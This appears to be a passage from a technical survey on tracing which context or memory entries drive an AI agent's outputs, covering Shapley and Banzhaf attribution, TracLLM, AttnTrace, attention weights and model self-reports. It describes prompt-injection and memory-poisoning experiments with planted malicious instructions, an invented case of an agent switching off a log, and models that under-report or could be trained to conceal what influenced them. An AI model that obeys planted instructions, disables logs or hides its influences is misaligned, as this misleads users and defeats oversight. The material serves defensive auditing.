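C adds 50 points to three of the four subsets of {A, B}, all but the empty one, so its Banzhaf value is 37.5. A adds 50 points to only one of the four subsets of {B, C}, which is {C}, so its value is 12.5. B also gets 12.5, and D gets 0. These values sum to 62.5, more than the 50-point gain, because Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the gain.

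The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, from an empty store to a full one, while the Banzhaf value gives every individual subset the same weight. Most subsets of a large store contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on subsets of about that size. With 98 sources, flipping a fair coin to keep or remove each one nearly always leaves between 35 and 63.

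ContextCite keeps or removes each source independently with equal probability. Under this sampling, the least-squares weight for a source equals its Banzhaf value $\beta_i$, which is the average outcome with the source minus the average outcome without it. For C, the averages are 47.5% and 10%, so the difference is 37.5 points. With enough ablations, ContextCite's weights are therefore Banzhaf values of the logit, shrunk slightly by the LASSO penalty.

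A linear fit can also produce Shapley values if it gives much more weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. This method, *Kernel SHAP*, is widely used to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found sources with larger top-k drops when they weighted subsets uniformly than when they used Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations.

### What a linear model misses

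Fitting the linear model to the four-entry store gives a baseline of −2.5%, to which A and B add 12.5 points each and C adds 37.5. Its predictions can be compared with the true success rates:

| Entries present (with or without D) | True rate | Linear prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10% | −2.5% |
| A or B alone | 10% | 10% |
| A and B | 10% | 22.5% |
| C alone | 10% | 35% |
| C and one of A or B | 60% | 47.5% |
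| A, B and C | 60% | 60% |

The linear model's most serious error is for C alone. An operator relying on the model would expect a 35% success rate after deleting both notes, but deleting both eliminates the gain. The operator would also expect deleting only A to reduce the rate to 47.5%, but that deletion has no effect. Fitting logits removes the impossible negative rate but still predicts 29% for C alone.

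The model makes these errors because it gives each entry a fixed effect, regardless of what else is in the context. A's real effect is 50 points if C is present and B is absent, and zero otherwise. A's weight of 12.5 is the average effect across the four combinations of B and C being present or absent.

Extra copies make this worse. With five copies of the note in the store instead of two, each copy would have a Banzhaf value of 1.6 points and a Shapley value of 1.7. A strong penalty or a little noise could reduce such small scores to zero, even though the agent still needs one of the copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information. They advise users to hold back some ablations and check the fit on them, for instance with the LDS.

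The LDS may not reveal the problem, though. Over all subsets of the four-entry store, it is 0.86, a high correlation, because the linear model correctly predicts a higher success rate for every subset that succeeds than for any that fails. Comparing predicted and actual success rates in percentage points would reveal the 25-point error for the subset containing only C.

One remedy is to score pairs as well as single entries. For entries $i$ and $j$, the interaction in the presence of a set $S$ is

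$$v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Averaged over subsets, this is −25 points for A and B, and +25 points for A and C or B and C. A negative interaction indicates that two entries duplicate each other, and a positive one that each strengthens the other's effect. D's interactions are all zero. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a set of workshop slides, suggests such *Shapley interactions* as a next step, because good attribution requires understanding how the highest-scoring documents interact. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the store, and forty entries have 780 pairs.

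### Eight drafts for four memories

Measuring $v(S)$ by running an agent takes a lot of compute, so one option is to test only some of the subsets. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) does this for an agent that manages an investment portfolio. The agent retrieves four past experiences for each decision. Testing all 16 subsets would take 16 drafts of the decision, but MemTrial generates only eight, one for each subset with an even number of experiences. It estimates an experience's Banzhaf value as the average result of the four drafts that used it minus the average result of the four that didn't.

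For the four-entry store, this design gives the correct values for A, B and C, but it gives D −12.5 points although D has no effect. Only one of the four even-sized subsets that contain D succeeds (the full store), while two of the four without D succeed ({A, C} and {B, C}). The design can't separate D's own effect from the three-way interaction of A, B and C. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this mixing, and on the benchmarks where they produced drafts for all 16 subsets, it increased the noise variance by only 13–17%. The problem could be larger in a store where two notes repeat each other and both depend on a third.

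MemTrial's results also show that a single measurement can be noisy. On one benchmark, the retrieved experiences had a detectable effect in only 2 to 4 of 56 months, about as many as expected by chance. MemTrial therefore pools its estimates across dates and similar experiences, and uses them only after they have predicted results on dates not used to make them.

### Searching long contexts in groups

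Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the sources, and a store of forty entries has over a trillion subsets. The usual approximation adds the sources in random orders and averages each source's credit across those orders. Each order still takes one pass through the model per source, and each pass is slow when the document is long.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of passes by scoring groups of passages first. Suppose an 18,400-word story is divided into 184 passages of 100 words, and we want to find the five most influential. TracLLM splits the passages into eight groups of 23, estimates a Shapley value for each group, and keeps the five groups with the highest values. It then halves each remaining group and repeats the scoring and selection until every group is a single passage. With 20 random orders, this takes at most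 roughly 1,200 passes, compared with 3,680 for scoring every passage directly. The later passes are also much faster because the discarded groups are no longer in the context.

AttriBoT's group search can miss A and B when they are in different paragraphs. TracLLM is less likely to miss them, because a group's Shapley value includes its effect when other groups are absent, so the groups containing A and B would both get some credit.

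TracLLM averages only the top 20% of a group's credits, on the grounds that most orders are little help in judging whether the group matters. It then takes the highest of this average, the leave-one-out score, and a score for the group by itself. Over all orders of the four-entry store, averaging the top 20% would give C 50 points, A and B 41.7 each, and D 0. This separates the notes from the irrelevant entry far more clearly than Shapley values of 8.3 do. The scores no longer add up to the gain, but that doesn't matter if the purpose is to find the entries that contribute.

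Wang and colleagues tested the method by planting a malicious instruction five times in long documents, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. Precision here is the share of the five reported passages that contained part of a planted instruction:

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds per output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 182–464 |
| Each passage by itself | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4–5 |
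| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 362–648 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1,703–4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 359–645 |

Leave-one-out does badly because the five copies of the instruction are redundant. TracLLM finds about as many of the copies as the Shapley approximation with 20 orders, and takes between a seventh and a fifth of the time. It also does better than ContextCite with a similar amount of computation, even though ContextCite had 500 ablations.

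But the fastest method in the table does almost exactly as well as TracLLM, in about a hundredth of the time. It scores each passage by whether it is sufficient by itself to produce the output, which works here because any one of the planted instructions is enough. Wang and colleagues also planted two texts that only worked together: one stated Bob's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to output it. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, scoring passages individually found 14% of the planted passages and TracLLM found 95%. A hazardous skill that needs both a procedure and a technical detail resembles this second case, so scoring passages individually would be a poor choice for finding it.

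With three planted instructions per document, deleting the passages that TracLLM reported also cut the attacks' success rate from 77–96% to at most 3%. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the memory of an agent that works with medical records. The agent's context held 50 stored experiences, three of them malicious. Across five versions of the attack, deleting the five experiences with the highest scores lowered the success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%. Because only three experiences were malicious, each deletion also removed at least two harmless ones.

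Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text if the output requires all of those texts or if any one of them is enough. The proof assumes that TracLLM uses exact Shapley values and reports at least as many texts as there are responsible ones. It doesn't apply to the four-entry store, which mixes the two cases by requiring C together with either A or B.

### Shapley values for documents, and for stand-ins

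Exact Shapley values are still feasible when the sources are a handful of whole documents. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) identify the main obstacle as the computation needed to evaluate each subset with a large language model, in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Randl and colleagues test at most ten subsets per document, so they cover all 32 subsets of five documents but only 100 of the 1,024 subsets of ten documents.

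In experiments with ten retrieved documents per question, a few documents had high influence values and the rest were near zero, consistent with ContextCite's sparsity assumption. The search system's ranking was often a poor guide to which documents were influential. Depending on the dataset and models, the top-ranked document was outside the three most influential for 16% to 77.5% of questions. The documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, so results may differ for longer ones.

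Other methods reduce the computation by calculating Shapley values for something simpler than the language model. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each context token with a vector that represents the words before it. To attribute a token in the response, it looks for context tokens whose preceding words are similar to those before the response token. A set of context tokens gets a value of 1 if the closest match in the set is the same token as the one in the response, and 0 otherwise. This rule is simple enough that an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values in time proportional to the length of the context, or to its square for a more general version.

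TokenShapley is good at finding passages that human annotators had marked as the source of a phrase. On QuoteSum, a set of 1,319 such examples, it was right 92.5% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83.9% for matching the model's internal vectors. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences each method chose and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. It fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and by 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 ablations. The annotators' labels are evidence that a passage supports a phrase, but only the news test measures an effect on the model. TokenShapley's Shapley values are exact only for a matching game that never runs the language model on a context with anything removed.

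*MaxShapley* (2025) makes a similar trade-off. A language model breaks the answer into weighted key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set, which makes the Shapley values quick to compute. Two sources rated 0.9 and 0.6 get Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.3, and two sources both rated 0.9 get 0.45 each. Taking the maximum handles duplicates well, but it can't represent a point that the model reached only by combining two sources. As with TokenShapley, the scores are corroborative rather than contributive.

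### The smallest set to delete

An operator can't work out which entries to delete from Shapley values alone, even exact ones computed from the agent's real success rates. A second store could have the same Shapley values as the four-entry store if its entries' effects simply added up, with C always contributing 33.3 points and A and B always contributing 8.3 each. To return to a 10% success rate, an operator would have to delete A, B and C from the second store. In the original store, deleting C is enough, and so is deleting both A and B. Because the two stores have the same scores but different smallest sets, no rule that uses only the scores can find the smallest set for both.

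Deleting entries in order of their scores and retesting after each step finds a set whose removal changes the output, though the set may be larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues delete five passages at a time. With ten planted instructions in a document, TracLLM needed an average of 2.11 rounds before the output changed, and the attack success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

Deleting entries in ranked order can also miss the set an operator would prefer to delete. In the four-entry store, this procedure deletes C first and stops there, because doing so removes the whole gain. An operator who needs C for harmless work has to delete A and B instead, which also removes all 50 points even though their Shapley values total only 16.7. The scores can still supply a shortlist of entries to test in combination, as in Chidichimo's method.

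## Attention weights and the model's own account as cheaper evidence

TracLLM can take ten minutes to trace a single output, while two other kinds of evidence take seconds to collect. A model computes attention weights on all the text in its context whenever it writes, and an investigator who runs the model can read them. An investigator can also ask the model which sources it relied on. Either kind of evidence helps someone decide what to delete only if it predicts what would happen after the deletion.

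### What an attention weight measures

Modern language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector that represents it, and units called *attention heads* update that vector with information from earlier tokens. To do this at a given position, a head computes a query vector $u$ from that position and a key vector $k_j$ from each token $j$ that it can draw on. The weight on token $j$ is

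$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{u \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then computes a third vector from each token, its value, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens.

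The simplest attribution score for a source averages the attention weights on its tokens over all heads, layers and response tokens. This score is appealing because the model has to compute the weights anyway and they look like shares of responsibility. But if note A receives 30% of the attention and note D receives 2%, it doesn't follow that A matters fifteen times as much.

A large attention weight on a note doesn't establish that the output drew on that note. A token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is small or if later layers don't use what it adds. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from earlier positions, so a large weight on the full stop that ends a note may bring in the content of the whole note, or of the note before it.

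### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on an older kind of network, the bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions. Their models had a single attention layer on top and performed tasks such as classifying film reviews. If attention shows which words are responsible for a prediction, its ranking of the words should agree with the leave-one-out ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over each dataset, $\tau$ lay between 0.05 and 0.44. For film reviews it was about 0.3, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

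Attention agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance in a simpler model that processes each word separately, where the correlation was 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM. This is consistent with the mixing problem, because each vector in the simpler model contains information about only one word. Transformers mix information between positions, as LSTMs do.

The second experiment changed the attention weights of a trained model and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the model put most of its weight on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so highlighting the words with large weights is misleading.

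Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this second argument. They pointed out that a trained component of the model computes the weights, so the model would never produce weights that someone else chooses for one review at a time. A review has 179 tokens on average, and the model combines them into a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same number. They held that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

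They then trained complete models to match the original's predictions while producing attention weights as different as possible. They had considerable success. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy although its weights differed from the original's by, on average, more than half the maximum possible amount. But the new weights were less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.91 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights for all words, and 0.70 with the new weights. The new weights did much worse than the originals on three of the four datasets and equally well on the fourth.

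The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention contains real information about which words matter for a task. They also confirmed that models with nearly the same predictions can have very different attention, and they advised caution to anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its answer. An operator who plans to delete something needs that faithful account. The relevant evidence is attention's weak correlation with leave-one-out results, which neither side disputes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view after altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

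Cohen-Wang and colleagues included plain average attention as a baseline in their ContextCite experiments. It came close to the ablation method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so an investigator with a new model can't tell whether attention will work well without running some ablations.

### Learning which heads to use

Averaging treats all heads alike, although they do different things. Earlier research identified *retrieval heads*, which copy information directly from the context. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates the difference between heads with a question about an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini correctly writes that the kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on exactly those three numbers in the game report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put theirs on apparently unrelated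 words.

Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient that reflects how useful its attention is for attribution. Let $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on source $s_i$, added over the tokens of the source and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i).$$

AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, it removes a random half of the sources 32 times, each time recording the probability of the original response. It then chooses the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the logits of those probabilities. The same coefficients apply to every response from a given model, so scoring a new one requires no further ablations.

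The training takes about 64,000 passes through the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for every response, so AT2 saves computation once an investigator has about 2,000 responses to trace. Once trained, AT2 computes each score in less than half the time of a single pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. On four question-answering and summarising datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's linear fit with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

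AT2 predicts the effect of removing several sources by adding up their scores, as ContextCite does, so at best it would repeat the linear fit's mistake of predicting a 35% success rate from the store that holds only C. Its training target is a correlation, which ignores scale, so AT2 learns which sources matter more than others within one context but isn't trained to get the size of the effect right. If a model could already answer from its weights, removing any source would change little, and AT2 could still rank one source far above the rest.

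### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different weakness, which is that duplicates lower each other's attention weights. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so a source gets less weight when another source has a similar key. Suppose that $e^{\beta}$ is 6 for the key token of note A and that the values for the rest of the context add up to 4. A's weight is then 6/10, or 0.6. If note B contains the same token with the same key, each of them gets 6/16, or 0.375, and with five copies each gets 0.18. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest weight among $m$ such tokens, which is $1/m$ when their keys are identical. In their tests, the largest weight on a malicious text fell as they planted more texts with the same aim.

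Duplication therefore affects attention weights less than it affects leave-one-out scores. A and B both score zero under leave-one-out, but they still receive some of the attention.

AttnTrace reduces the dilution by scoring each source in many smaller contexts:

1. It draws a random 40% of the sources and puts them in the context, followed by the recorded response.
2. It runs the model once and averages the attention on each token over all heads, layers and response tokens.
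3. It scores each source in the sample by the mean of its five highest-weighted tokens, on the grounds that a few tokens, such as full stops, carry most of the useful signal.
4. It repeats this 30 times and averages the scores, counting a source as zero whenever it wasn't drawn.

B is missing from about 60% of the samples that contain A, and in those samples A gets the attention it would otherwise share with B. The last step also adds some noise. A source appears in 12 of the 30 samples on average, and one that happens to appear in 15 gets a 25% higher score for that reason alone.

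The tests, run on Llama-3.1-8B, planted five malicious texts per question, and each method picked the five passages it ranked as most responsible for the model's answer. On MuSiQue, the planted texts were instructions to give a specific wrong answer, placed in contexts of about 11,000 words. On HotpotQA, they were documents that supported a false answer, placed among 50 retrieved documents.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false documents | Seconds |
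| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Each passage by itself | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| The model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

Across all six datasets, AttnTrace was at least as precise as TracLLM and 15 to 19 times faster. Scoring each passage by itself fails when two texts work only in combination. TracLLM found 98% of such texts in the instruction attack and 91% in the false-document attack, while AttnTrace found 98% and 99%.

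AT2 did worse than plain averaging on all three datasets with false documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads differ between tasks, which is hard to reconcile with AT2's good results from general training data. The two papers also measure different things. AT2's own tests measure how well a score predicts the effect of deletions, while Wang and colleagues' tests count every planted document as responsible, whether or not the model used it. When any one of five false documents would be enough to produce the output, a method could miss some of them and still be right about what drove it.

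Deleting the reported passages is a better test for an operator. When each context contained three planted instructions, removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the success rates of six kinds of attack from 57–86% to 1–3%. But the planted texts were extreme cases, because each was written to dictate one particular output. A procedure that makes an agent somewhat better at many tasks may show up much less clearly in its attention weights.

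### The heads behind a citation

Citations are the form of model self-report that users see most often. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined how a model produces them internally. They asked Llama-3.1-8B short factual questions, each with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into the other, to see whether this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop.

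When a model is asked "What is the capital of Uganda?" and given a document that names Kampala, a component in the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the internal values at that word in the question between a run that cites the document and one that doesn't was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is worded the same in both. Many attention heads in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the citation. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30%, so the decision to cite seems to require several conditions at once.

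The internal values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, although they should matter a great deal if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may depend on matching names between the document and the question, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This agrees with the experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which a planted phrase was enough to attract a citation.

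Multiplying the outputs of the responsible components by 1.2 recovered over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. A developer could therefore make a model cite more without changing how it uses its documents. The evidence comes from one small model and a uniform set of simple questions, and the patching measured only the decision to cite, not whether the document had caused each answer. The result is still a good reason to doubt that an ordinary citation identifies what caused the answer.

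### What an outside auditor can use

AT2 and AttnTrace require the attention weights, and activation patching also requires changing the model's internal values. Only someone who runs the model has that access. Scoring a recorded response by ablation requires its token probabilities, which a company may not provide. Counting outcomes in new outputs requires only permission to submit an altered context and read the result, and asking the model for a self-report requires no more.

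For closed models, Wang and colleagues used attention weights from a substitute, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave Llama the context and the closed model's response, and AttnTrace scored the passages using Llama's attention weights. Across six closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, this method found 87–92% of the planted instructions. Deleting the reported passages cut the attacks' success rate from 38–82% to at most 3%.

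These results are encouraging, but the planted instructions spelled out both the question and the answer, so almost any model would connect them to the response. A substitute model is less likely to work when using the text requires a capability it lacks. For example, if a strong model can turn a terse technical note into a working method but an 8-billion-parameter model can't, the smaller model's attention may not show that the note mattered.

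An auditor can still use a substitute to rank the entries, then test the highest-ranked ones on the real model by deleting them and counting how often the agent succeeds. The operator must hand over the full context, including the retrieved entries, because an auditor who has only the agent's outputs has no entries to delete.

### Asking the model what it used

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models accurately report when supplied information has changed their answer. They gave a model a question with a suggested answer, and asked it to end its response with a line naming whatever the answer relied on, or "none". To determine whether the suggestion had changed the answer, they removed it and sampled four more answers. If the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of the four reruns, they counted the suggestion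 as influential. If the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, or hadn't followed the suggestion in the first place, they counted it as non-influential. They excluded cases where the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two reruns.

The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often the model credits influential information and how often it does not credit information that made no difference. A model that always answers "none" or always credits everything scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

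The remedy, called CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own responses after rewriting only the last line to match the measured influence. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. The following are balanced accuracies before and after training:

| Information | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's suggestion | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.87 |
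| Tool output | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.86 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.56 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.87 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.64 → 0.85 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| Claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.58 |

Qwen3-8B still scored 0.50 after training with shuffled labels, so the gain doesn't come from learning the format. Telling the untrained model the exact criterion raised its score only to 0.51. A version trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning scored 0.74 on the reasoning but still 0.50 on the final answer, the only part users see.

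A model could score well just by checking whether its answer matches the suggestion. Models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone has suggested it, so agreement with a wrong suggestion is strong evidence of influence. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this shortcut doesn't help. Balanced accuracy still rose from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller gain than on all answers.

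Performance on unfamiliar cases was uneven. Rewording the templates for question metadata and for claimed expertise shrank Qwen3-8B's gains to 0.04 and 0.08. The model improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on long passages that argued for a false answer to a science question, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when two sources supported conflicting answers. In those conflicts, however, both Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where it was influential. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

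The failure on system-prompt notes matters most for agent memory, because the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and is a natural place to put stored rules and preferences. None of the training variants improved reporting of these notes, although Zhou and colleagues did not try including such notes in the training data.

Their labels also fail in the same cases as leave-one-out, because each label comes from removing one piece of information. By this definition, the accurate report is that the agent relied on neither note A nor note B. The experiments with several sources used only sources that disagreed, so they don't show how a trained model would handle two notes that agree.

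An auditor has another reason to be cautious about a model's self-report if the model or its developer might be hiding something. Zhou and colleagues warn that the labels used to train a model to disclose influence could also be used to train it to conceal influence. An attacker can also corrupt a self-report by planting instructions in the context that tell the model to cite the wrong text.

### From a shortlist to a deletion

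Attention weights and self-reports work best for choosing which entries to ablate. At twenty runs per test, leave-one-out on forty entries takes 820 runs and still misses every redundant pair. If AttnTrace narrows the forty entries to five, an operator can test all 32 combinations of those five in 640 runs, leaving the other 35 entries in place.

The shortlist may leave something out. Suppose it contains A and C but not B. Deleting A alone leaves the success rate at 60%, which could mean either that A is irrelevant or that a copy of it exists elsewhere. Two more sets of runs can settle which is true. The agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks with only A and C in the context, and on 10% with only C. So A supplies something necessary, and another entry must be replacing it in the full store. It is also important to test the exact deletion the operator intends to make. Removing the whole shortlist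 would lower the rate to 10%, but only because C is on it. If the operator then kept C and deleted only A, the agent would still succeed on 60% of the tasks.

Building the shortlist is harder for a capability gain than for a single bad output, because each attention score covers only one recorded response and the investigator has to combine scores from many successful runs. Some entries will score high without contributing to the success of those runs. For example, the formatting preference D shapes the text of every answer, so it may receive steady attention regardless of whether it helped. Comparing successful runs with failed ones should help identify these entries, because D would receive attention in both.

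These signals can replace ablation when a single mistake does little harm and the investigator can check the results in bulk, as when shortening a context to improve answers. On HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved answers more than choosing passages with 32 ablations per question, and took a fraction of the computation. If some of the choices are wrong, the investigator can tell from the average accuracy whether the method is still worthwhile. Deleting an entry to remove a dangerous skill is a single decision, so there is no average to check, and only a rerun without the entry gives direct evidence that the deletion worked. Zhou and colleagues say the same of their own method, advising that in high-stakes settings a model's statement about what it used should complement rerunning the model, not replace it.

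## Attribution across a multi-step agent run

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a memory it reads early can affect the last step by changing the ones in between. Rerunning the agent without that memory can therefore mean several different experiments, depending on which step the investigator restarts from, whether they keep the agent's recorded reasoning, and whether they remove the memory from the context or from the store. The same memory can account for almost none of the effect in one experiment and most of it in another.

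### Direct and total effects

Deleting a memory from a recorded run while keeping the reasoning that followed can understate the memory's effect. Suppose an agent reads a memory at the start of a task, reasons for several steps and then switches off a log. Given the full recorded context, the model assigns that action a probability of 0.90. When an investigator deletes the memory but keeps the recorded reasoning, the probability falls only to 0.88. But when the investigator reruns the task from the start, the agent switches off the log in 90% of runs with the memory and 20% of runs without it.

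Let $m$ be the memory, $h$ the steps between reading it and acting, and $a$ the action. The *direct effect* keeps the recorded steps fixed:

$$p(a \mid m, h) - p(a \mid h) = 0.90 - 0.88 = 0.02.$$

The *total effect* lets the agent take those steps afresh, so it averages over all the steps that the agent might take with the memory and without it:

$$\sum_{h'} p(h' \mid m)\, p(a \mid m, h') - \sum_{h'} p(h')\, p(a \mid h') = 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70.$$

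In this invented case, nearly all of the memory's influence passed through the agent's reasoning. If the agent read the memory and then wrote "logging slows this job down, so I'll disable it", that sentence stays in the context after the memory is removed. The recorded reasoning in effect duplicates the memory, so it hides the memory's influence just as note B hides note A's.

Leave-one-out scores and ContextCite keep the recorded text fixed, so applying them to the last action of a run measures direct effects. Deleting a memory also removes its influence on the agent's earlier reasoning, so the total effect is a better guide to what the deletion will do.

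The direct effect can also depend on a context that the agent would almost never produce, such as reasoning that quotes a note it has not read. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates this with a small artificial example, which replaces one step's action with a fresh draw and pins every later step to the recorded run. When the fresh draw differs from the original, the agent would have taken the pinned next step only one time in ten.

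### What to compare a rerun with

Measuring a total effect requires a baseline. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, defines the effect of an event as the score of the recorded run minus the score of a run re-executed without the event. But the recorded run is only one sample, and its score may be high by chance.

Mahale's example has four steps, of which the first and third do nothing. The second is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. In the recorded run both are 1, so the outcome is 1. Restarting from the first step also draws a new retrieval, so the outcome averages 0.5, the same as when restarting from the retrieval itself. Measured against the recorded run, the first step and the retrieval therefore both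 have an effect of −0.5, although of the two only the retrieval influences the outcome.

The simplest remedy is to compare edited reruns with unedited reruns from the same point. For the log, this means comparing 20% with the 90% from fresh runs, not with the one run that prompted the investigation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach, running the agent forward many times after each change and reporting a distribution of outcomes. Its basic operation resamples one decision and changes nothing else, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance at that step.

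Mahale's remedy is to reuse the random draws of the recorded run for all later steps. The two irrelevant steps then score exactly zero, but so does the retrieval in about one run in ten, when the fourth step happens to reverse it. In those runs, changing the retrieved value from 1 to 0 changes the final step from 0 to 1, and the average stays at 0.5. The retrieval still has a direct effect of 0.25, in one direction or the other, so even a score of exactly zero doesn't prove that a step had no effect. The cancellation is complete only because the two values have equal weight, but partial cancellation could occur in any system where a memory pushes the agent one way and its later steps compensate. Mahale derived these results from the artificial example, and the experiment he designed for a real system has not been run.

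Restarting from the middle of a run saves time, but the restored state has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the restoration. Runs restored from a snapshot differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

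The snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Saving that position removed every difference between the restored copies and the live run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the error, because five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states. None of the differences changed the final grade, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they would change what a real model does. They recommend replaying the unedited history, comparing it with the live run and reporting how often the two agree. They found no agent replay method with a reported agreement rate.

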